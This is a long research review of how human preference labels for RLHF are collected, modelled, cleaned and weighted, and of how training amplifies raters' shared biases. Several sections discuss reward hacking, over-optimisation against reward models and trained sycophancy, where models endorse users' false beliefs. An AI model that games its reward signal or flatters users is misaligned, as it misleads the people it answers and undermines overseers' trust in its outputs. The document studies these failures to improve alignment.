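Experiments on noise-robust training often don't test for biases that all raters share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it describes as a standard protocol, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed proportion of randomly selected pairs. The swaps are meant to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory human labels. But random swaps are the errors that averaging handles best, so a method can pass this test and still learn a shared bias.

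### What a noise model can identify

The simplest refinement gives each rater k their own sensitivity, a_k:

P(rater k picks 1 over 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−a_k(r1 − r2))).

A rater with a_k = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and one with a_k = 0 answers at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses this range to describe how committed a rater is to the task. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also allow negative values, which let the model reverse and use the labels of a rater who consistently picks the worse answer.

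This model can separate careful raters from careless ones only because it assumes that everyone shares one set of scores. It also fits the data equally well whether most raters are right or most are wrong, because reversing the sign of every score and every a_k leaves each product a_k(r1 − r2) unchanged.

Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every rater and every score at zero, so that the majority determines the direction of the learned preference. They simulated each group of four raters 200 times. The method found the right direction every time when three raters were reliable and one reversed the true preference, but never when one was reliable and three reversed it. When training started from large random scores instead, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters.

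A single number per rater also cannot describe someone who is reliable on most pairs and misled on others. When the simulated adversary reversed only a quarter or half of their labels, the method gave them a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so it largely ignored all their labels, including the correct ones.

A reversed rater also need not be malicious. If most people in a group like detailed answers and a few like short ones, the minority will look like adversaries on pairs that differ mainly in length, and a model with negative trust values will count their votes for brevity as votes for detail.

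Hierarchical models assume that rater parameters come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a rater with few labels stays close to the group average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare tasks, uses such a model to smooth the labels while keeping differences between annotators. This makes good use of scarce data but cannot reveal an error that the whole group shares.

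Adding a bias term for each pair doesn't solve that problem. In the worked example, the shared bias lowers the choice probability from 0.8 to 0.4, which lowers the score gap by 1.79, from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to −0.41. A model with both a true gap and a bias term for this pair can estimate only their sum, because a pair with a true gap of −0.41 and no bias would produce the same labels. More raters make the estimate of the sum more precise, but to separate the two parts, the developer needs outside information, such as known correct answers or an experiment that varies the suspected cause of the bias while holding quality fixed.

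Ghafouri and colleagues extend their objection about random utility to these richer models. They argue that the models still don't clearly distinguish a label with no information about values from one that is informative only under a particular wording. They add that a symmetric noise model accounts poorly for the leniency of inconsistent raters in PluriHarms.

### Whether correcting or filtering labels improves models

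A classic method by Dawid and Skene (1979) estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together, from items that several people have judged. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that comparisons of language model outputs often lack such repeats. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by using the language model in training as a second opinion. If the model currently gives probability p to the rater's choice, and the rater's estimated reliability is q, the label is correct with probability

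w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.2, w is 0.69, and the label keeps most of its influence. With p = 0.05, w falls to 0.32, and training gives more weight to the opposite choice. A rater's estimated reliability is the average w of their labels. The method works well if the model is usually right. If the model shares the raters' bias, the few raters who don't have that bias will be estimated as unreliable. The proof that the method recovers true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned one could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

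Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt the Dawid–Skene method to datasets with several labels per pair, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Both teams trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. These are the win rates after adjustment for length:

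| Study and training data | Standard training | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% |

The gains are fairly consistent, at about three or four points. The largest gain in Cao and colleagues' main results was 7 points, for another model, Mistral-7B. But that experiment treated all the labels as coming from a single rater, so it did not test the value of telling raters apart. The gain also depended on the reliability assumed at the start of training. The reported run began at 0.9, while three other starting values gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

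Some of the improvement may come from dropping contested pairs. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and removed them from training. Removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence was much less effective, raising the length-adjusted win rate by half a point and lowering the unadjusted one.

The broadest comparison of filters is *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets and trained a model on each result. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It removes a pair if most of six existing reward models disagree with the label. Ten of the 13 methods lowered the average score on UltraFeedback, and eight did on HelpSteer2. Filtering can help,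 but a developer who picks a filter without testing it could easily make the model worse.

Removing suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing labels by majority vote raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the same labels lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that some labels contain no preference to correct, although here the prompts were at fault as well as the raters.

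All these results depend heavily on AI judges or reward models to score the trained models. A filter that brings the labels closer to AI judges' ratings could raise those scores whether or not people liked the results. Yeh and Li checked their judge, GPT-4o, against human verdicts on 50 examples and found good agreement, but only for one dataset and one filter. They also point out that without known correct labels, nobody can tell how many sound judgments a filter removes.

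A small set of trusted labels would help. In the worked example, a developer who suspects a bias could collect labels on 20 pairs of the suspect kind for which the better answer is known, and conclude that the bias is real if 12 or fewer labels are correct. This rule would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss the bias about 2% of the time. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few clean labels to correct a reward model trained on many noisy ones, whose error rate can differ from pair to pair.

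On subjective questions, someone must first decide which labels are clean. *CleanRM* includes the example of raters who value emotional validation and may therefore choose a different answer from the "true preference". A developer who treats these raters' choices as noise has already decided that emotional validation should not count.

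## The view that raters should state how much better an answer is

Even a correct preference label leaves out how much better the chosen answer is. One answer may correct dangerous medical advice and another may only fix a misplaced comma, but a preference dataset records each as one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers are therefore collecting the wrong kind of data, whatever its quality. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer, a measure economists call willingness to pay.

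### Same comparisons, different models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that sees only which answers people prefer can always find the model they prefer. The proof needs just two prompts. Suppose two models give identical answers except to a medical question, which Model 1 answers better, and a request for a poem, which Model 2 answers better. Two people agree about both comparisons but weigh them differently (the numbers are invented):

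| | Medical question | Poem | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Model 1 better by 100 | Model 2 better by 1 | Model 1 better by 99 |
| Second person | Model 1 better by 1 | Model 2 better by 5 | Model 2 better by 4 |

Both people give the same preference labels, so a training method produces the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. More labels would not help, because the two people would agree on every possible comparison.

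Real training seems to sacrifice performance on some prompts to improve it on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases could come from overfitting or bad labels.

Score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model reflect only how often people choose one answer over another, so they can't show how much better the chosen answer is. Nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, and nearly everyone also prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, so the model gives both improvements about the same gap.

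The theorem covers only choices between answers to the same prompt, and other simple choices can reveal weights. For example, a rater could say which of two improvements matters more. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under reasonable assumptions, enough rankings of this kind determine utility up to the choice of zero and unit. Developers could also ask, as in choice experiments, whether the rater would take the worse answer for free or the better one for $2. The proof is therefore a good reason to collect information about the strength of preferences, but developers can do that without making raters state a number.

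### Dollar amounts as training targets

In Whitfill and Slocum's method, the rater puts the better answer on top and enters the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. Training then looks for scores r that minimise the sum, over all items, of

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²,

where w is the stated amount. The paper also applies this squared error to direct preference optimization. A second theorem shows that, if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and every pair of answers, the method always selects the most preferred model.

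The dataset contains over 25,000 items, with conversations from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled the items, with only one rater per item. Some raters stated amounts in dollars, while others valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation so that raters who state larger amounts don't count for more. Raters reported that stating an amount made an item take about 6–10% longer.

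### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge each model as a whole. Raters compared the answers to each prompt, stated how much better one was, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. The two methods selected different models in 48 trials. The published percentages imply that the rater was indifferent between the models in 12 of these, and that training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 32 of the other 36.

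This is the paper's best evidence, because neither method used the overall preference. But the same rater seems to have supplied both the amounts and the overall preference, and could have made them match by adding up the amounts. According to the appendix, the researchers piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded the one that looked promising, so the 7-point gain may partly reflect that selection.

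The second experiment replaced the raters with a reward model whose scores were treated as correct. One copy of the language model Mistral-7B learned from the exact differences between answers' scores, and another learned only from which answer scored higher. The first copy reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after more than 14,000. Human estimates of how much better an answer is may help far less, because they contain errors that these score differences did not.

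The third experiment trained the same model on the human data:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer the higher score | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
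| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Neither version did much better than chance on held-out pairs. The version trained on amounts did better on the pairs with large amounts, as expected from its training objective. The gain was 3 points when importance was measured more independently, by the AI judge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Arena-Hard, training on amounts raised the number of wins by about 55%, but the model still won fewer than 6 comparisons in 100.

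The paper reports no standard errors for these results, which depend heavily on the strength of the training penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the unweighted figures were 50% for choices and 65% for amounts. With a stronger penalty, both were 34%, well below chance. Amounts scored higher than choices on the weighted measures at all three settings, but a 3-point difference is hard to interpret when results vary this much between settings.

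Ordinary training did clearly better on style, scoring 66.7% against 55.6%. Whitfill and Slocum see this as a sign that ordinary training wastes effort on unimportant improvements, but a developer who buys human labels mainly to improve tone and style would see the lower score as a drawback. The style result may also rest on very few items, since the percentages match 6 and 5 correct out of 9.

### Are the stated amounts good enough?

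Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that an ideal study would sometimes take the raters' money and give them the better answer, but they never collected a payment. They justify this with a 2005 meta-analysis of hypothetical bias, from which they conclude that real and hypothetical amounts are "not majorly dissimilar". Their method also removes the effect of uniform exaggeration, such as a rater doubling every amount, because it divides the amounts by their standard deviation. Uneven exaggeration would still be a problem, for example if raters overstated what they would pay for safety but not for style.

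They also argue that money is a familiar scale and that raters still judge one answer relative to another. The second point partly answers an old objection to asking people for numbers, which is that people are often more accurate when they compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave online workers seven tasks, such as estimating the distances between cities. Some workers entered numbers and others only chose the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. For distances, 46% of these were wrong, against 17% of the comparisons workers made directly. For advertising taglines, which have no correct answer, the researchers counted disagreements instead and found almost no difference (31% against 29%). Whitfill and Slocum's raters choose the better answer first, so a poor estimate of the amount doesn't change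 which answer wins.

Whitfill and Slocum use three checks of the data to argue that the amounts raters state are meaningful. The first is that the amounts, once normalised, have a smooth distribution with a single peak. They add that this distribution is more peaked than the Bradley–Terry model implies. But the model's assumption is about the random error in judging a given pair. It lets the true gaps between answers vary from pair to pair in any way, so the shape of the distribution across pairs cannot refute it.

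The second check is a pair of examples, one with a high amount and one with a low amount. In the high one, the rejected answer to a question about data structures is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code. Raters can evidently spot a broken answer, but the example provides little evidence about finer judgments.

The third check compares prediction errors. On held-out items, the model trained on amounts predicted the amounts with a mean squared error 55.9% lower than that of the model trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that choices lack. This comparison favours the model trained on amounts, because it can achieve a lower error just by getting the scale right. Suppose a set of predictions correlates 0.3 with the amounts and varies as widely as they do, and both average zero. Its mean squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 times the variance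 of the amounts. Multiplying every prediction by 0.3 reduces the error to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 times the variance, which is 35% lower, without adding any information. A fairer test would first rescale the predictions of the model trained on choices to fit the amounts as well as possible.

The method also assumes that each dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have already spent, which is reasonable for sums of a few dollars. Comparing raters is harder, because a dollar means more to a poor rater than to a rich one. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation helps if all raters get a similar mix of items. But if one rater gets serious medical questions and another gets small talk, the division shrinks the serious differences and enlarges the trivial ones. That would distort the relative weights of prompts, which the amounts were supposed to provide.

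Raters may also value an answer differently from the developer. The theorem concerns one person's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum take that person to be the developer, but the raters state what they themselves would spend. A healthy undergraduate might offer little for a correct answer about a rare drug interaction, while the developer of a medical chatbot would badly want that answer to be right.

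Survey researchers would also check whether raters state similar amounts when they see the same items again, and whether they state a larger amount for an answer that fixes two errors than for one that fixes a single error (a scope test). The appendix describes neither check, so the data don't show whether the ratings would pass. In valuation surveys, stated amounts tend to be less consistent than choices when the questions are repeated. The appendix does report about 67% agreement between raters on a small separate set. Raters earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to guess what others would enter.

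### Grades instead of dollars

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" already give a rough measure of strength. Developers who use them in training usually assign them numbers, here 1 and 3. The margin method subtracts the number from the gap in scores before computing the ordinary loss, so a strong preference calls for a wide gap. The scaled method multiplies the ordinary loss by the number, as if the label appeared that many times. The table shows the loss when the preferred answer already scores 1 higher:

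| Method | "Slightly better" (1) | "Much better" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Squared error | 0 | 4 |

Of these four, only the squared error rises when a gap is too wide. The others keep falling as the gap grows, even if the rater called the difference slight.

The gains from grades have been uneven. Meta found in *Llama 2* (2023) that the margin made its reward model more accurate on clearly different answers, but also pushed scores towards the extremes. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). NVIDIA had more success with the scaled method and used it again for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) suggests that scaling makes training more robust because labelling errors are more common among slight preferences,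 which get less weight.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses the data, rather than hand-picked numbers, to learn how large a gap in scores corresponds to each grade. In one comparison, this reduced a reward model's errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The *ResponseRank* experiments used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people label each pair. Adding the raters' stated strength improved the reward model's score on a newer version of RewardBench by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement among the four raters improved it by 3 points. But agreement can't replace a measure of importance, since raters may all agree about something as minor as a spelling error.

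### When plain choices work better

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding grades can produce a more accurate ranking. In their model, raters pick the better item more often when the gap between the two is wider, but their grades for how much better it is follow the same distribution for every pair. A close pair therefore gets as many "much better" responses as a lopsided one, so the grades only add noise.

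Suppose 60% of responses favour the better answer, and half the responses in each direction are "much better". Without grades, each response counts as +1 if it favours the better answer and −1 if it doesn't, so the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. With grades, "much better" responses count as +3 or −3 and the rest as +1 or −1, so the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 5 − 0.4² = 4.84. How reliably the total comes out positive depends on the squared mean divided by the variance, which is 0.042 without grades and 0.033 with them. The graded total therefore needs about 26% more responses to be equally reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that plain choices do better once there are enough comparisons, though in their simulations of two items, grades could still do better in small samples.

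The result depends on the assumption that grades are unrelated to the true difference. Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and AI ratings of chatbot answers, where large differences are rarer than small ones. This shows how common each grade is overall, but not that raters grade close and lopsided pairs alike. A retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests they don't. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 59% if they had called it "slightly better". If grades were unrelated to the true difference, the two rates should be about equal, but the sample is so small that the gap could be chance.

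Xu and colleagues also tested their result on film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they used the ratings of 70% of the users to predict which film each remaining user would rate higher. Counting how many users preferred each film predicted this better than adding up the differences in ratings. But the test scored only the direction of each preference, which a majority count is well suited to predicting. It did not measure whether the sums were better at identifying films that some people loved.

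Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, reach the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. They assume that grades, converted to numbers between 0 and 1, average out to the share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 80%, a plain label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. Suppose raters can also answer "same", which counts as 0.5, and 40% do so while 60% choose the first answer. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

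In simulations by Liu and colleagues, going from plain labels to five grades raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0%. A reward model generated the labels so that the assumption was guaranteed to hold, so the experiment shows what grades could add if raters used them as intended. To help real raters do this, Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructions define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Raters would then predict other people's choices, and would again give the top grade to both the spelling correction and the medical one.

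Even if every grade is accurate, a developer with many users has to decide whether people with stronger preferences should have more influence on the model. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer one answer (a grade of 1) and 40 strongly prefer the other (a grade of 3). Counting people favours the first answer by 60 to 40, but adding their grades favours the second by 120 to 60. Xu and colleagues assume in their model that this conflict doesn't occur, and Whitfill and Slocum avoid it by considering only one person's preferences.

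## The view that valuation surveys are a poor guide to feedback data

The case for stated amounts relies on a method from valuation surveys, and the case against current labels relies on evidence of those surveys' failures. Both rest on the assumption that judging two chatbot answers is much like valuing a river. A sceptic can reply that the tasks differ too much for the findings to carry over. Some of the differences make feedback data more trustworthy than valuation data, but others make it less so.

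### Differences in favour of feedback

Raters can see both answers, while a survey respondent has to imagine a clean river from a few paragraphs and trust that the clean-up would work. Even Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that raters judge something more directly. This makes feedback data more trustworthy, at least when everything that matters about an answer is visible on the screen. When an answer gives advice on a drug dose, the rater also has to imagine the part that matters, which is what would happen to the person who followed it.

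Preference labels also only have to rank answers, not value them in money. Suppose a clean-up costs $50 per household and households would really pay $40 each, but the survey inflates their answers by half, to $60. The project then wrongly looks worth its cost. A rater who overvalues two answers by half, or by the same fixed amount, still picks the better one, because the choice depends only on which answer scores higher. This advantage follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment. Errors that favour one answer over the other, such as a bias towards long, confident or flattering answers, don't cancel out.

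Practice is a more doubtful advantage of feedback data. A survey respondent may vote on a river only once, while a paid rater may compare hundreds of answers and learn what to look for. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on the raters' work. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Practice with this kind of guidance makes labels more consistent, but it also teaches raters what the researchers like. Telling respondents which votes were correct would ruin a valuation survey, because the survey is meant to measure the respondents' own preferences.

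Finally, developers can check some answers for truth, whereas nobody can look up what a remote coast is worth. Labels are least needed where such a check exists, but the check can expose a bias that probably also affects answers that can't be checked. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used factual questions to measure how often reward models favour an answer that agrees with a user's mistake. A developer who finds this bias on trivia has good reason to suspect it on politics or personal advice. Valuation researchers rarely get such a clear warning, so this is another reason feedback data is safer to rely on.

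### Judging someone else's request

Survey respondents answer for their own households, but raters often judge replies to requests they didn't make. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, a nurse may want one number and a worried parent may want to know when to call a doctor. The rater has to guess who is asking. This guesswork probably makes labels a less reliable measure of what users want, though no experiment described here tests that. PRISM participants and Arena visitors avoid the problem because they judge replies to their own prompts.

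That arrangement may have its own drawback. People who judge replies to their own prompts may prefer a reply that shares their misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from prompt authors therefore produce more sycophantic models (ones more likely to endorse a user's false belief) than labels from independent raters do. Independent raters would not fully remove the bias, because a rater may choose the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief. If the conjecture is right, prompt authors are worse than independent raters at judging whether the prompt author is mistaken, even though they know better what they wanted from the reply.

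### Errors that training enlarges

The biggest reason feedback data is riskier than valuation data is that a reward model's errors can grow, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. The bias in a survey stays the same size. If dislike of taxes lowers the estimated value of a clean river by 10%, the published figure is 10% too low.

A short calculation shows how a modest bias grows. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting model. Its exact solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

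(starting probability of y) × exp(β·r(y)),

where r(y) is the score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores flattering answers about 0.4 higher. If flattery appears in 10% of the starting model's answers, training changes its share as follows:

| β | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
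| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 86% |

A survey of the same raters would just have reported the 60–40 split.

Real scores also vary within each group of answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of exp(β·r) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. With gentle training (small β), the group with the higher average score becomes more common. With harder training (larger β), a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. In an invented case, every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5% score 3. The agreeing answers average −0.8, and training at β = 0.5 makes them rarer, but training at β = 1 makes them more common.

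Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write many answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

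Optimisation therefore strengthened both good and bad tendencies. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it doesn't trace the bias to particular raters. The paper bases that link on its theory and on a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in the raters' own state could affect a reward model in the same way.

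### What the over-optimisation experiments measured

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of what happens when training pushes a score too far. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised against these learned models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one scored highest by the learned model.

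The learned score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would usually write. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

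Random error in the learned score can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the learned score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Answers with a learned score of 3 then have an average gold score of 1.5. The average gold score rises half as fast as the learned score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

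The effect also appears with human raters. When Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge the summaries, light optimisation improved them, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found similar curves for direct preference optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the problem persists across all these methods.

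However, none of this directly measures how much optimisation enlarges raters' errors. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the labels were perfect by construction, so the fall in the gold score came entirely from what the reward models failed to learn. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between labels and what people really want as a second source of over-optimisation, which their set-up does not capture. If all raters shared a bias, the gold score would include it and could keep rising while the answers got worse.

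An earlier summarisation project comes closer to showing this with real people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that a model allowed to move further from its starting point earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Its raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the trained model copied heavily. Stiennon and colleagues recount that the raters thought the summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The researchers noticed the problem because they compared the labels with their own judgment.

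The usual remedies aim to improve the reward model, not the labels. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduce over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends combining several reward models, which helps when each makes different mistakes. But models trained on the same biased labels can all learn the same bias, and a larger model may learn it more accurately.

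Another precaution is to stop earlier. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks doing harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 6 to the useful K, while best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000 already uses about 10. The experiments behind this work contained only independent label errors, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. With a shared bias, the safe amount of optimisation could be smaller.

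A developer who knows which bias to look for can offset it by subtracting a penalty from the score. In the flattery example, a penalty of 0.4 on flattering answers would keep their share at 10%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising, but using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they did not test it in training.

The same effect can occur with surveys. A government that surveyed people about 1,000 possible projects and built the one with the highest estimated value would probably pick one that the survey overvalued. Training makes such selections on a far larger scale, but this difference is a poor reason to ignore valuation research. If anything, it suggests that the tests applied to surveys are too lenient for feedback data, because a bias that an economist could tolerate in an average may do real damage in a training target.

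### Raters' beliefs about the system

Raters' choices can also depend on what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who sees a flawless drive along the cliff and prefers it may teach an imperfect car to take that road.

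The researchers first simulated this on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random some of the time, and a simulated rater compared its paths while assuming a certain rate of random moves. These are the average returns after training, where higher is better:

| Actual rate of random moves | Rater assumes none | Rater assumes the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
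| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the rate of random moves helped raters train the two agents that made the most of them, but at a rate of 0.1 the rater who wrongly assumed there were none produced the better result. Overestimating the rate could also do harm. When the agent made no random moves but the rater assumed a rate of 0.5, the return fell from 7.92 to 3.47.

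For the human study, the researchers recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving along the same route, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, for example by staying behind a slow vehicle that the faster car overtook. After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence.

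People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect size was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, but with 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

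The confidence filter is a weakness because participants reported their confidence after watching the video. If the crash changed which comparisons people felt sure about, the group averages could differ even if nobody changed an answer. Analyzing all the answers would help rule this out. Beliefs about this car are also hard to separate from a general sense that driving is dangerous. When the researchers asked which skills the car should learn, GPT-4 rated the replies from the group that saw the crash as more worried about safety, but people might write such replies for either reason.

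The study does not directly address text, but a similar effect is plausible there. A rater who trusts the model may prefer a definite answer to a tax question, while a rater who doesn't may prefer an answer that sends the user to the official rules. This probably makes feedback data riskier than valuation data, because a survey can state what a clean-up will achieve, even if some respondents doubt it, whereas nobody knows during labelling exactly how capable the trained model will be. The paper recommends telling raters about known limitations and showing them representative samples of what the current model does. Showing only its successes or only its failures would bias the labels.

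### Whose preference a label should measure

Paid raters work under a developer's guidelines, so their labels may not report their own preferences at all. Whether this makes the data better or worse depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's judgment to cases that the developer has no time to decide, give evidence about something, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can concern either facts or the public's views, and each role calls for different raters and different checks:

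| Purpose of the label | Suitable raters | Suitable check | Disagreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who decide as the developer would | Agreement with the developer's own labels | Mostly noise |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | Mostly error |
| Give evidence about the public's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither kind of agreement | Part of the finding |
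| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Something to settle by a fair rule |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they preferred applicants who agreed with the developers' labels at least 75% of the time. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in the evidence category, because it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Many projects leave the raters' role unclear. Raters told only to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, their own values or what they take to be community standards, and the dataset then mixes all three. Lambert also lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

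Valuation surveys belong in the third row of the table, since they ask a sample of people what they would pay or choose. Their lessons apply most directly when labels are meant to show what users or the public want. In that case, training raters to agree with the developer biases the data. If the developer wants its own policy applied, the same training improves the data, and a closer comparison is teaching examiners to mark to a common standard. What the labels are meant to show also determines whether the copied summaries were a labelling error or what the raters wanted.

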